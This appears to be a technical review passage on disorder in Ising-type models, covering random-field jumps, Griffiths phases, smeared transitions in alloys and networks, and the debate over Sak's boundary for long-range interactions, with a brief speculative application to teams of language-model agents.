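The critical width of 0.80 applies to a bell-shaped distribution, in which most units are close to indifferent. Suppose instead that half of the units have a preference of exactly +c and the other half exactly −c, with c between 0 and 1 and no noise. If the majority m exceeds c, the units that prefer the other side join the majority and everyone agrees. If m is smaller than c, every unit follows its own preference and the split is 50–50. Either outcome persists once reached. Unanimity has the lower energy when c is below 1/2, and the even split has the lower energy when c is above 1/2, so the equilibrium value of m drops from 1 to 0 at c = 1/2.

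The jump can persist even when preferences vary somewhat within each camp. With camps centred on +0.45 and −0.45, each with a width of 0.2, a starting majority of more than about 70–30 grows to near-unanimity, and a smaller one shrinks to an even split. With a single Gaussian of the same overall spread (width 0.49), even a tiny majority grows to 97–3. The variance of the preferences is therefore not enough to predict the population's behaviour.

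In *Tricritical points in systems with random fields* (1978), Amnon Aharony found that the transition becomes discontinuous at low enough noise whenever the distribution of preferences is symmetric and has a minimum at zero. The avalanche argument makes this plausible. Near an even split, few units are close to indifferent, so a small majority switches few of them. A larger majority can switch units in the range where opposing preferences are most common, and each switch there triggers more. If the distribution has a single peak at zero instead, the feedback is strongest at the start and weakens as the majority grows, so the transition is continuous.

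A tricritical point separates continuous transitions from jumps. For two Gaussian camps without noise, Crokidakis and Nobre find this point where the width of each camp and the distance of its centre from zero are both about 0.48. If the camps are wider than 0.48, the transition is continuous at every noise level. At the tricritical point, the cubic term in the expansion vanishes, so order grows as the distance from the threshold to the power 1/4 instead of 1/2. Where the transition is a jump, the correlation length stays finite, so there is no reason to expect universal exponents.

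It is less clear how far this carries over to grids. In four dimensions, a noise-free analysis agreed with the all-to-all result that two-valued preferences give a jump and Gaussian ones do not. In three dimensions, Crokidakis and Nobre report that studies conflict because the order-parameter exponent is again very small. A diluted iron compound, Fe_xMg_(1−x)Cl₂, which physicists treat as a real random-field magnet, provides some experimental support. Its jump disappears when the iron share x falls to about 0.6, which Crokidakis and Nobre interpret as the preferences becoming more spread out.

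### A test on births, phones and applause

Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, argues that the random-field Ising model gives a unifying framework for many sudden social changes. He and Quentin Michard had already tested one of its predictions in 2005. In *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, they treat each person as having a fixed preference and responding to public information (the common field) and the average choice of others. They reason that this average is often public, through sales figures or polls, so assuming all-to-all contact is realistic even though nobody consults everyone else.

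The prediction concerns how fast opinion changes while the common field drifts. Just above the critical width, write u = m + h and expand the equation for m, which gives

h = εu + bu³,

where ε = 1 − 0.80/s measures the distance from the critical width and b is a constant. The rate at which u responds to h is 1/(ε + 3bu²). It peaks at 1/ε and falls to half that when u is about √(ε/3b), which corresponds to a change in h proportional to ε^(3/2). Hence

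peak height ∝ (peak width)^(−2/3).

A population four times closer to the critical width has a peak four times as high and one-eighth as wide. Without imitation, the peak would match the distribution of preferences. Its area would be fixed, so a peak one-eighth as wide would be eight times as high, and height would vary as width to the power −1. Closer to the critical width, the peak contains less of the total change, and the long, slow tails on either side contain the rest.

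Michard and Bouchaud rescaled each series to the same total change, computed its rate of change and fitted a bell curve to the peak. They then plotted the peaks' heights against their widths on logarithmic axes and fitted a line.

| Data | Cases | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in birth rates, 1950–2000 | 12 European countries | −0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Growth in mobile phones, 1994–2003 | 5 European countries | −0.62 ± 0.07 |
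| End of applause, 2003 and 2004 | 17 of 22 recordings | −0.64 ± 0.07 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the first two values.) All three exponents are within one quoted error of −2/3. If the quoted errors are standard errors, the birth-rate exponent is 2.6 standard errors from −1, and the other two are more than five. But the line for phones is fitted to only five points.

Applause comes closest to a controlled experiment. The recordings were made in one Paris concert studio, where two audiences of about 1,000 people each heard 11 performances. In the model, each listener has a preferred time to stop clapping, which shifts with the loudness of the room. Most endings tapered off, some over more than ten seconds, but two were so abrupt that their length could not be separated from the hall's echo. The model predicts abrupt endings when listeners imitate each other strongly enough. Michard and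 Bouchaud left out several noisy recordings and one with a two-stage decay, which they suggest can happen when half an audience stops and the other half continues. In that case, two groups would describe the preferred stopping times better than a single bell curve.

The data are consistent with the model's universal behaviour, as Castellano and colleagues say, but several alternatives remain open. The prediction assumes that the common field drifts at the same pace in every country, and the bell curve used in the fits lacks the long tails that the theory requires. Errors in the measured widths also flatten a fitted line, so a true exponent of −1 would look somewhat closer to −2/3. Michard and Bouchaud put the typical error at about 20%. For widths spread evenly over a factor of ten, this would flatten the line by only about a tenth, so it probably does not fully explain the applause data.

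More fundamentally, the exponent provides little evidence about fixed preferences. The Curie-Weiss model, which has identical units and passing noise, has an expansion of the same form just below K = 1 and so gives the same exponent, −2/3. The data are therefore evidence for imitation, and to some extent for the mean-field class, but they cannot show whether people's preferences differ permanently or only fluctuate. The test also has little power to detect imitation where people respond only to those nearby. Dahmen and Sethna's exponents for a three-dimensional grid imply a value of about −0.98, practically the same as with no imitation.

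Michard and Bouchaud concede that no single data set is particularly impressive and rely on the agreement among the three. They had also tried US crime statistics, but the states behaved too similarly for a fit. Systems in the same universality class share several exponents, and Michard and Bouchaud measured only one. The model also predicts the distribution of avalanche sizes, which would be harder to match by chance, but measuring it requires records of when individual people changed their minds.

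## Rare clusters: Griffiths phases and smeared transitions

Harris's argument averages over large blocks, and the equation for fixed preferences averages over the whole population. These averages can hide a few exceptional places. When non-magnetic atoms replace part of a magnet at random, some patches keep all their magnetic atoms by chance, and such a patch can order while the material around it stays disordered. This patch is an example of a rare region, a cluster that by chance is much more strongly coupled than the rest. Large rare regions are extremely uncommon, so they affect the whole system only if each contributes a great deal.

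### Two competing exponentials

The contact process is the simplest case. Suppose that a fraction p of the sites, chosen at random and fixed, activate their neighbours only weakly. Suppose also that the population as a whole is below its threshold, so that all activity eventually dies out. A cluster of s sites contains no weak site with probability

(1 − p)^s = e^(−bs), where b = −ln(1 − p).

Activity could last forever in an infinite cluster without weak sites. In a finite cluster of s sites, it ends when all the sites are vacant at once. If each site is vacant with probability q at a given moment, the probability that all s are vacant is roughly q^s. The typical time until activity ends therefore grows as (1/q)^s, or e^(as) with a = ln(1/q).

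After a time t, the clusters that are still active are those with e^(as) > t, which means s > (ln t)/a. The probability of a cluster that large is e^(−b(ln t)/a), and so

active fraction ∝ t^(−b/a).

In his 2006 review, Vojta obtains this law from an integral over all cluster sizes, following work by A. J. Noest in the 1980s. (Counting active sites instead of active clusters adds only a factor of ln t.)

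With p = 1/2, each extra site halves the probability of the cluster. The exponent then depends on how much each extra site prolongs the cluster's activity. The table omits constant factors.

| Time | Active fraction if each site multiplies the lifetime by √2 (b/a = 2) | Active fraction if each site multiplies it by 4 (b/a = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 3 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
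| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 |

At time 10,000, the surviving clusters have at least 27 sites if b/a = 2 and at least 7 if b/a = 1/2. The average lifetime is infinite when b/a = 1/2, because the sum of e^(−bs) e^(as) over all sizes s diverges whenever a exceeds b.

The exponent b/a is not universal, because the share of weak sites determines b, while a depends on how far a strong cluster is above its own threshold. As the activation rate rises past the threshold of a system without weak sites, a grows from zero, so b/a falls continuously until the disordered population reaches its own, higher threshold. The range between the two thresholds is called a Griffiths phase, after Robert Griffiths, who studied rare regions in diluted magnets in 1969. Below this range, activity dies out exponentially fast. Within it, activity decays as a real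 power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, even though the system is not at a critical point. An experimenter can recognize the phase because the slope of that line changes with the parameters.

The power law also ends in a finite population. Among N possible places for a cluster, the largest rare region has about (ln N)/b sites and lasts about N^(a/b) time steps. For N = 1,000, this is about 32 steps when b/a = 2 and a million when b/a = 1/2. After that, at most a few clusters are left, and the remaining activity decays exponentially.

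### When rare clusters matter

A cluster's lifetime does not always grow exponentially with its size. Vojta's classification starts from this fact and weighs how quickly clusters become rarer with size against how quickly their contribution grows. In an ordinary diluted Ising magnet, an ordered patch of s units behaves like one large unit, and its response to a weak field grows only as s², while the probability of finding it falls as e^(−bs). With b = ln 2, the product s²e^(−bs) is about 0.1 for 10 units and about one in a million for 30, so large patches contribute almost nothing.

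The classification depends on the effective dimension of a rare region, which is the number of directions in which it extends without limit. For the contact process, time counts as one of these directions because a strong cluster stays in place throughout the process. If the effective dimension is below the lower critical dimension, a rare region cannot order on its own, and its contribution grows at most as a power of its size. If it equals that dimension, the region still cannot order on its own, but its contribution grows exponentially with its size and can offset its rarity. If it is higher, the region orders on its own.

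| System | Rare region | Effective dimension | Lower critical dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising magnet with missing atoms | finite patch | 0 | 1 | negligible effects at equilibrium, ordinary critical point |
| Contact process with fixed weak sites | finite patch, permanent in time | 1 | 1 | Griffiths power laws |
| Ising magnet with disorder constant along lines | strip of unlimited length | 1 | 1 | Griffiths power laws |
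| Ising magnet with planar defects | slab of unlimited area | 2 | 1 | smeared transition |

The magnet with disorder constant along lines is the McCoy-Wu model from the discussion of unequal couplings. Barry McCoy found that the response of units on its surface to a weak field is infinite over a range of temperatures above the critical one. This infinite response comes from rare strips. The transition is still sharp, since order appears at a single temperature, though according to Vojta the infinite response caused some confusion about this. Symmetry also matters, because the lower critical dimension is 2 for magnets whose units can point in any direction in space. By the same rule, planar defects in these magnets would give Griffiths power laws and no smearing.

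The ordinary diluted magnet also relaxes slowly in its Griffiths phase, even though its equilibrium properties hardly change. To reverse an ordered patch of width L, a wall between +1 and −1 must sweep across it, which takes a time that grows exponentially with the wall's area, L^(d−1). In two dimensions, the system's memory of its initial state fades as e^(−c(ln t)²), where c is a constant. This is slower than an exponential but faster than any power of time. Simulations have found a different curve, which Vojta takes as a sign that the predicted law appears only after a very long time. When units can point in any direction, a patch can turn gradually without a wall. The memory then fades as e^(−c√t), and simulations agree well with this.

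Two magnets in the same universality class can have different Griffiths phases, because Griffiths effects depend on details that don't affect critical behaviour. If missing atoms are the only disorder, no patch is stronger than the undiluted magnet, so the Griffiths phase ends at the undiluted magnet's ordering temperature. If the disorder follows a bell curve, an infinite sample contains some patch strong enough to order at any temperature, so the Griffiths phase has no upper temperature limit. Vojta's classification assumes short-range interactions, disorder that favours neither state, and rare regions far enough apart to act independently.

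### How a transition smears out

One example is a three-dimensional Ising magnet made of flat layers, in which a fraction p of the gaps between adjacent layers have weak bonds and all other bonds are equally strong. By the same calculation as before, the probability that a slab of L layers has no weak gap is e^(−bL). Because the slab is infinite in two directions, it behaves like a two-dimensional Ising model and can order by itself.

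Thick slabs order at higher temperatures than thin ones. A slab of L layers orders at about A/L^(1/ν) below the threshold of the undiluted magnet, where A is a constant and ν ≈ 0.63 is the correlation-length exponent of the clean three-dimensional magnet. At a distance r below that threshold, the ordered slabs are therefore those thicker than (A/r)^ν. Adding up their probabilities gives the order parameter:

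m ∝ e^(−b(A/r)^ν).

With p = 0.2 and r measured in units of A, the exponential factor is 0.39 at r = 0.1, 0.017 at r = 0.01 and 3 × 10⁻⁸ at r = 0.001. The slope on logarithmic axes is 0.6, 2.6 and 11 at these points, so the tail has no critical exponent. A researcher who measures only part of the tail may still mistake it for a power law. Researchers fitted a power law with an exponent of about 3.6 to an early simulation of a similar model with up to 1,000 layers. Vojta suspects that the model's high share of weak bonds, 50%, made the true form of the tail hard to extract. At that share, the thickest slab among 1,000 layers has only about ten layers. Later simulations with up to a million layers matched the exponential tail.

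In the layered magnet, a thick slab orders while the layers around it are still far from ordering. Its influence on them fades exponentially with distance, over a length that changes only slowly with temperature. Fluctuations do not link distant slabs at any temperature, so the correlation length across the layers stays finite, whereas it diverges at an ordinary continuous transition. Once some slabs have ordered, they act on the rest of the magnet like a weak common field, which rules out a later sharp transition. All ordered slabs still end up with the same majority, because each is infinitely large and so even an arbitrarily weak link aligns them.

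Vojta also describes simulations with short-range bonds, on 200 layers of up to 280 × 280 units. The researchers averaged over 240 random arrangements for weak-bond shares of 20%, 25% and 30%. In all three cases, the logarithm of m plotted against r^(−0.627) gave a straight line while m changed by more than a factor of ten. At smaller m, the finite size of the samples bent the line. In one sample, at 2% below the undiluted magnet's threshold temperature, only the thickest slab had clearly ordered, and the next thickest was just starting to.

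### Evidence from two materials

Rare regions barely affect the equilibrium properties of ordinary diluted magnets, and in 2006 Vojta knew of no experiment that had confirmed the singularity Griffiths predicted for these magnets. The best evidence for rare-region effects comes from quantum phase transitions, which occur at absolute zero as the composition or pressure of a material changes. In the theory of these transitions, time acts as an extra dimension. Impurities that stay in place extend along this dimension as lines, which raises the effective dimension of rare regions and strengthens their effects.

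Nickel is magnetic, but randomly replacing between 11% and 12% of its atoms with vanadium suppresses the magnetism down to absolute zero. With slightly more vanadium, nickel-rich clusters remain magnetic inside a non-magnetic metal. A cluster's probability and its energy scale both fall exponentially with its size, and a low energy scale means that the cluster reverses slowly. As with the lifetimes above, the two exponentials combine into a power law with exponent λ = b/a. At temperature T, only clusters with an energy below T respond freely to a weak field. Their number grows as T^λ and each responds in proportion to 1/T, so the total response, called the susceptibility, varies as T^(λ−1). At very low temperature, the magnetization in a field H varies as H^λ, so the same λ has to fit both measurements.

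*Quantum Griffiths Phase in the weak itinerant ferromagnetic alloy Ni1-xVx* (Ubaid-Kassis, Vojta and Schroeder, 2009) reports measurements on samples with 9% to 15% vanadium. Fits to the susceptibility between 30 and 300 kelvin gave λ close to 0 at 11.4% vanadium and about 0.97 at 15%. At 2 kelvin, the magnetization followed a power of the field between 0.3 and 5 tesla, and above 12% vanadium its exponent matched the one from the susceptibility. These ranges cover only a factor of 10 in temperature and 17 in field, too little to establish a power law on their own. The agreement between the two exponents and their steady change with composition are stronger evidence.

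Below 10 kelvin, the susceptibility rises faster as the metal cools, and its exponent no longer matches the one from the magnetization. Ubaid-Kassis and colleagues suggest that this probably happens because the clusters influence one another through the conduction electrons and the largest ones freeze, although an imperfectly random distribution of vanadium could also be responsible. They observed freezing at 0.19 kelvin in a sample with 12.25% vanadium.

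Earlier claims rested on weaker evidence. Vojta (2010), in *Quantum Griffiths effects and smeared phase transitions in metals*, reviewed many reports of power laws in heavy-fermion compounds, metals whose electrons behave as if hundreds of times heavier than normal. He found none of the early experiments truly convincing. Different measurements on the same compound often gave different exponents, and power laws also appeared in compounds far from any magnetic transition or with little disorder. In one uranium-copper-palladium compound, λ was about 0.7 at the critical composition, where it should be zero, and changed little beyond it. The nickel alloy has none of these problems, but the theory was originally developed for antiferromagnets, in which neighbouring moments point in opposite directions, and nickel is a ferromagnet.

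Rare regions also occur on the magnetic side of the transition, as Wang, Gebretsadik and colleagues (2016) found in *Quantum Griffiths phase inside the ferromagnetic phase of Ni1-xVx*. After they subtracted the magnetization that remains without a field, the rest again followed a power of the field, from about 0.1 or 0.2 tesla up to 5 tesla. The exponent was smallest near 11.6% vanadium, their revised value for the critical composition, and rose almost equally on both sides. Existing theories do not explain this symmetry. Wang and colleagues also implanted muons, short-lived particles that probe the magnetic field where they stop. In a sample with 11% vanadium, about 20% of the volume remained outside the ordered state even at the lowest temperature. They attribute this to fluctuating clusters cut off from the ordered bulk, and their magnetization data give a similar fraction. The muon result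 is the most direct evidence that such clusters exist, because it does not depend on fitting a power law.

The main example of smearing is strontium ruthenate, a metal that loses its magnetism as calcium replaces strontium. In a metal, the conduction electrons damp the fluctuations of magnetic clusters. If the magnetic moments can only point up or down, Vojta's theory predicts that clusters above a certain size stop flipping and order on their own, so the transition no longer happens at a definite composition. Nozadze (2013), in *Quantum phase transitions in disordered magnets*, reports that order in a random alloy of this kind persists at every composition short of complete replacement. The probability that a patch of n sites contains no calcium is (1 − x)^n, where x is the calcium share. For n = 20, raising the share from 40% to 50% makes such patches about 40 times rarer but does not eliminate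 them.

*Disorder promotes ferromagnetism* (Demkó, Bordács and colleagues, 2012) tested this on a single film, 10 by 4 millimetres, whose composition changed along its length. According to *Strong-disorder magnetic quantum phase transitions* (2013), the calcium share ran from 13% to 53%, and the microscope could resolve differences of about 0.1 percentage points. The magnetization and the temperature at which order appeared both fell off in long tails towards the calcium-rich end, and the magnetization did not drop to zero at any one composition. On a logarithmic scale, both tails matched the theory of smeared transitions, which puts the threshold of a hypothetical material without disorder at 38% calcium.

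*Metallic Quantum Ferromagnets* (2015), a review, notes that the film's phase diagram differs markedly from earlier ones, including those of other films. Smearing could explain this, because the tail is very sensitive to whether atoms of the same kind cluster together. In model calculations, clustering over less than two atomic spacings moved the apparent threshold from 50% to 100% calcium. But if the theory fits such different thresholds, measuring a threshold is unlikely to refute it, so the shape of the tail is the better test. *Investigation of anomalous thermodynamic and transport properties of Sr1-xCaxRuO3 (x ≥ 0.8)* (2018) replaces the usual critical value of about 70% calcium with a critical range, but it adds little independent support because it bases this range on measurements of a film with continuously varying composition.

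### Networks with separated parts

Rare regions need some isolation from their surroundings, which they have on a grid. A block of 31 × 31 sites has only 120 of its 961 sites, or 12%, on its edge. In a network where the number of new nodes doubles with each step outwards, about half of all nodes within any given distance of a starting node lie in the outermost shell, so a large cluster has about as much contact with the outside as within itself. The topological dimension D captures this difference. It is finite if the number of nodes within ℓ steps grows as ℓ^D, and infinite if the number grows exponentially.

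Muñoz, Juhász and colleagues (2010) studied the contact process in *Griffiths Phases on Complex Networks*. On random networks, which have infinite topological dimension, they found Griffiths phases when nodes differed permanently in their rates. This is possible because the strong nodes can form separate fragments. In a random network with an average of three links per node, this happens when fewer than a third of the nodes are strong. On networks of finite topological dimension, an irregular pattern of links could produce a Griffiths phase even when all nodes were identical.

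Many real networks consist of modules that contain smaller modules. Moretti and Muñoz (2013), in *Griffiths phases and the stretching of criticality in brain networks*, found Griffiths phases in artificial networks of this kind and in maps of the connections in the human brain and in the worm *C. elegans*. They argue that a brain could show critical-like behaviour over a range of conditions, without fine tuning. Because they simulated the activity on measured connections, their results show that the wiring can support a Griffiths phase but don't establish whether living brains are in one. The worm has only 302 neurons, which limits how long a power law can last.

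In *Smeared phase transitions in percolation on real complex networks*, Hébert-Dufresne and Allard (2019) studied when randomly retained links connect a large part of a network. They argue that smearing also occurs in several real networks often used as benchmarks, and that in some cases the transition is better described as a sequence of transitions in different parts of the network. A smeared transition strictly requires infinite parts, and each real network is a single finite sample, but they claim that the gradual onset reflects the structure of these networks as well as their limited size.

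### Teams of agents

Applying these results to language-model agents is a matter of inference, because the evidence above comes from magnets, alloys and simulated networks. With uniform all-to-all contact, no cluster is isolated. Suppose that half of the agents have an imitation strength of K = 1.5 and the other half K = 0.3. All of them see the same average m, so a steady population satisfies

m = ½ tanh(1.5m) + ½ tanh(0.3m).

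The slope of the right-hand side at the origin is the average imitation strength, 0.9. This is below 1, so a large population stays evenly split. If the strong imitators instead form a large team and see only each other, that team settles at about 93–7, while the remaining agents stay at 50–50.

Separate teams could therefore act as rare regions. If an experimenter gradually strengthened imitation in several large, dissimilar teams, each team would order at its own threshold. Order in the whole population would build up team by team, much as it does slab by slab in the layered magnet. The early simulation with the misleading exponent is a fairly close analogue, since all units within a layer interacted with each other.

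However, a slab keeps its order indefinitely only because it is infinite. A finite team of N members eventually loses its majority by chance, after a time that grows roughly as e^(aN). In the Curie-Weiss model with K = 1.5, a is about 0.115. Ignoring constant factors, a team of 20 therefore keeps its majority for about 10 rounds and a team of 100 for about 100,000. In a run of 200 rounds, the larger team would look permanently ordered, so slow decay could be mistaken for a smeared transition.

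Whether that decay follows a power law depends on the team sizes. If they are random and exponentially distributed with a mean of 10, b is about 0.1, and the share of teams that have never lost their initial majority would fall roughly as t^(−0.9). With 100 such teams, the largest would have about 46 members and keep its initial majority for about 200 rounds, so the power law could cover at most two factors of ten in time. Experimenters usually choose team sizes themselves, and if all teams are the same size and equally strong, the share falls exponentially.

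The teams must also keep the same members and stay separate from one another. If agents change teams every round, no cluster lasts long enough to hold its own majority. If every team reads the same message board, the overall average influences them all again, and they may no longer act independently. In the nickel alloy, weak long-range interactions between clusters are probably why the power laws fail below 10 kelvin.

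## Long-range and all-to-all interactions

Many populations fall between a grid, where units respond only to close neighbours, and all-to-all contact. People may follow mostly local opinion, for example, and hear a little from far away. The standard model for this lets the coupling between two units fall with the distance x between them as

J(x) ∝ x^(−(d+σ)),

where d is the dimension and σ sets how quickly influence fades. In a plane with σ = 1, a unit ten times as far away has a thousandth of the influence. As σ falls to −d, distance stops mattering and the model turns into the Curie-Weiss model. (If σ is zero or negative, theorists divide the couplings by their sum, which would otherwise grow without limit as the population grows.)

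### Why reach can matter

Suppose opinion varies gently across the population as a wave of wavelength 2π/q. The wave's energy exceeds that of a uniform population by the sum of J(x)(1 − cos qx) over all distances. For links much shorter than the wavelength, 1 − cos qx is about q²x²/2. The number of units at distance x grows as x^(d−1), so links of length x together contribute in proportion to q²x^(1−σ).

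If σ is above 2, these contributions add up to a finite total, and the energy is proportional to q², as it is when only neighbours interact. If σ is below 2, the total keeps growing until x reaches about 1/q, which gives

q² × (1/q)^(2−σ) = q^σ.

For σ = 1.5 and a wavelength of 628 units (q = 0.01), q^σ is 0.001, ten times q². Long links therefore raise the energy of gradual variations and suppress the fluctuations that shift critical exponents away from their Curie-Weiss values.

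Whether they suppress them enough depends on σ. At a small distance r from the threshold, the energy of a wave is proportional to r + q^σ. The two terms are equal at q = r^(1/σ), so the correlation length ξ grows as r^(−1/σ). The squared amplitude of a wave is inversely proportional to its energy, and it follows that the squared fluctuation of the average in a block of width ξ is about ξ^(σ−d). The square of the order parameter in Curie-Weiss theory is proportional to r, which is ξ^(−σ). Near the threshold the fluctuations are therefore negligible if d − σ > σ, or

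σ < d/2.

With contact between neighbours only, 2 takes the place of σ, and the same comparison gives the upper critical dimension of 4.

When σ is above d/2, the exponents vary continuously with σ until interactions weaken so quickly with distance that the system behaves like one with short-range interactions. The table gives the ranges for the Ising model from *The long-range Ising CFT* (Zheng, 2026). The boundary where short-range behavior begins is disputed in two and three dimensions.

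| Dimension | Mean-field exponents | Exponents vary with σ | Beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | no transition |
| 2 | σ below 1 | 1 to 1.75 | short-range exponents |
| 3 | σ below 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.96 | short-range exponents |

In the middle range, systems with the same d and σ still share their exponents. Zheng checked this in one dimension by computing the same exponent from several models. One of them is a two-state quantum system coupled to a bath of vibrations, whose history behaves like a long-range Ising chain. Three numerical methods agreed to within 1% over most of the range. The agreement matters because, as Zheng says, most of the results come from long calculations by AI models that are hard to verify line by line.

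### A transition on a line

Long-range interactions can give the Ising chain a phase transition, which it lacks when only neighbours interact. If all units in the chain agree and only neighbours interact, flipping a block of L units takes an energy of 4J, whatever the block's length. If units a distance x apart instead have coupling J/x^(1+σ), every link between the block and the rest of the chain adds to the energy. Across each end of the block there are x links of length x, up to x = L, so the total energy grows as L^(1−σ) when σ is below 1.

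| Block length | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 154J | 25J | 9.9J |
| 10,000 | 1,594J | 43J | 10.4J |

Noise favours flipped blocks because their ends can lie in many places, but this effect grows only as the logarithm of the block's length. For σ = 0.5, the energy of a flipped block grows much faster than that, so order survives weak noise. For σ = 1.5, the energy levels off and noise eventually destroys the order, as in the short-range chain.

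At σ = 1, if the units on each side of a single wall have average states of m and −m, the wall adds an energy of about 2Jm² ln L, where J is measured relative to the noise. The freedom to place the wall anywhere adds an entropy of about ln L. Walls therefore multiply once m² falls below 1/(2J), so order has to disappear in a jump rather than gradually.

*Crossover duality for the quantum long-range Ising chain* (Rong, 2026) summarizes the rigorous results, which agree with this rough argument. The chain orders for all σ between 0 and 1, and also at σ = 1, where m jumps. The exponents vary widely within this range. The correlation-length exponent ν is 1/σ in the mean-field range, so it falls to 2 at σ = 0.5. Close to σ = 1, the formula Zheng quotes gives 1/ν ≈ 2√((1−σ)/2), or ν ≈ 5 at σ = 0.98.

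### The disputed boundary

The dispute is about the value of σ at which long-range interactions stop affecting the exponent η. At a critical point, the correlation between two units falls with distance x as x^(−(d−2+η)). An energy of q^σ gives η = 2 − σ if fluctuations do not change it. In 1972 Michael Fisher, Shang-keng Ma and Bernie Nickel found no change to this value of η in the first two orders of an expansion around σ = d/2. They placed the boundary at σ = 2, where q² overtakes q^σ. For the two-dimensional Ising model, η would then fall to 0 as σ approaches 2 and jump to the short-range value of 1/4.

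J. Sak proposed a different boundary in 1973. He argued that fluctuations at the short-range critical point turn q² into q^(2−η_SR), where η_SR is the short-range value of η. The long-range term q^σ has to compete with this altered term, so the boundary lies at

σ = 2 − η_SR,

which is 1.75 for the two-dimensional Ising model. The two values of η meet there, and the jump disappears.

The coarse-graining exponents of the two-dimensional Ising model lead to the same boundary. When blocks of width ℓ replace single units, a common field grows by a factor of ℓ^(15/8). A long link joins two blocks, so this factor enters twice. Distances measured in blocks are also shorter by a factor of ℓ, which contributes ℓ^(−(2+σ)). In total, the coupling between distant blocks changes by

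ℓ^(15/8 + 15/8 − 2 − σ) = ℓ^(1.75−σ).

At σ = 1.9, long links thus weaken only slowly under coarse-graining, and still have 35% of their original strength when blocks are 1,000 units wide. Rong spells out the second part of Sak's account, which is that averaging over short distances produces only smooth functions of q, such as q², so it cannot alter the coefficient of q^σ. If so, η = 2 − σ holds exactly throughout the long-range regime.

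### Simulations that reject Sak

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Sak's criterion for statistical models with long-range interaction*, simulated the two-dimensional Ising model on grids up to 8,192 units wide. They measured η and R_p, which they calculated from clusters of agreeing units joined by random links. R_p is the probability that a cluster wraps around the grid in both directions, minus twice the probability that no cluster wraps around it at all. In the short-range class, R_p is zero at the critical point.

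| σ | η, Fisher, Ma and Nickel | η, Sak | η, measured | R_p, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.335 ± 0.004 | −0.342 ± 0.005 |
| 1.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.293 ± 0.003 | −0.207 ± 0.009 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.273 ± 0.003 | −0.065 ± 0.008 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 ± 0.001 | 0.001 ± 0.002 |

Up to σ = 2, the measurements agree with neither theory. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the exponents vary up to σ = 2 and then jump slightly. Earlier simulations gave conflicting results. Erik Luijten and Henk Blöte, using grids up to 1,000 units wide, supported Sak, but their value of η at σ = 1.75, 0.286 ± 0.024, was too uncertain to clearly distinguish 0.25 from 0.335. Marco Picco later used grids up to 5,120 units wide and found η = 0.332 ± 0.008.

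All of these values are extrapolated to an infinite grid, so they depend on how quickly one assumes that finite-size effects fade. If Sak is right, the effect of long links at σ = 1.875 fades as L^(−0.125), where L is now the width of the grid. It would shrink by only about a third between L = 256 and L = 8,192. The fits that Xiao and colleagues tabulate for R_p at this σ assume a faster decay, either L^(−0.6) or L^(−0.5). Changing from L^(−0.6) to the slower L^(−0.5) already moves the limit closer to zero, from −0.204 to −0.185.

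A rough calculation shows how much slow corrections could matter. The fitted curve for R_p rises from about −0.34 at L = 256 to −0.21 at L = 8,192. A curve through the same two end points with a correction proportional to L^(−0.125) has a limit of about +0.02, very close to the short-range value. It is off by up to 0.02 at the sizes in between, so this correction alone probably does not describe the data. Defenders of Sak's boundary still have to show that the slow corrections it implies can reproduce both R_p and η at these sizes.

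Xiao and colleagues also rely on their earlier simulations of magnets whose units can point in any direction in a plane or in space. On a flat grid, such magnets have no long-range order with short-range couplings, but with long-range couplings the simulations showed order for every σ up to and including 2. This is a clearer signal than a small shift in an exponent. It is weaker evidence about the Ising model, however, because Sak's formula requires a short-range η, which these magnets either lack or have only as a value that varies with temperature. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that an extension of the Mermin-Wagner theorem implies no order at σ = 2, and they leave the discrepancy unresolved. If the theorem applies, slow decay can look like permanent order in simulations of this size, right at the proposed boundary.

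### Field theory on both sides

Li, Chen and Deng (2026), in *The 4-ε Expansion for Long-range Interacting Systems*, challenge Sak's argument itself. Fisher, Ma and Nickel's expansion is reliable only near σ = d/2. Li, Chen and Deng instead work just below four dimensions, where the whole range from σ = d/2 to σ = 2 is narrow enough for one approximation to cover. With ε = 4 − d and δ = 2 − σ, they obtain for the Ising model

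η = δ + (1/27)(ε − 2δ)³/(2ε − 3δ).

The second term vanishes at the edge of the mean-field range and grows to the short-range value at σ = 2. On this account η has no jump, so the boundary can stay at 2. *Perturbative Renormalization and Universality Diagram for Long-Range Quantum Criticality* (2026) uses a similar expansion and reaches the same boundary for quantum systems.

The formula is too inaccurate to check the simulations against, since in two dimensions it gives a short-range η of 0.07, while the exact value is 0.25. A more serious problem is that Li and colleagues set the q² term to zero at the start, because simple power counting makes it negligible for σ below 2. Sak argued that fluctuations change how this term compares with the long-range term, so the calculation leaves out one of the two terms that have to be compared. Li and colleagues conjecture that, near the short-range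 critical point, the long-range term grows as ℓ^((2−η_SR)(2−σ)/2). At σ = 1.9 in two dimensions this exponent is +0.09, whereas the block calculation above gives −0.15. The block calculation uses only exactly known exponents of the short-range Ising model, and those who put the boundary at 2 have not yet identified which step in it fails.

Connor Behan, Leonardo Rastelli, Slava Rychkov and Bernardo Zan proposed a theory that supports continuity at the disputed boundary. It starts from the short-range critical point and couples it to an additional field that carries the long-range influence. The coupling is weak near Sak's boundary, so they could calculate exponents there, and η = 2 − σ follows directly. Rong extends the idea to quantum chains and tests it numerically on up to 128 sites. The results are consistent with the theory, but the extrapolation uses two exponents taken from the theory,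 and Rong stresses that it is not an independent measurement. In the same model, earlier estimates of another exponent differ by up to 0.07 near the boundary, depending on whether the fit assumes a power law or a logarithm. This difference is nearly as large as the gap between 0.25 and 0.335.

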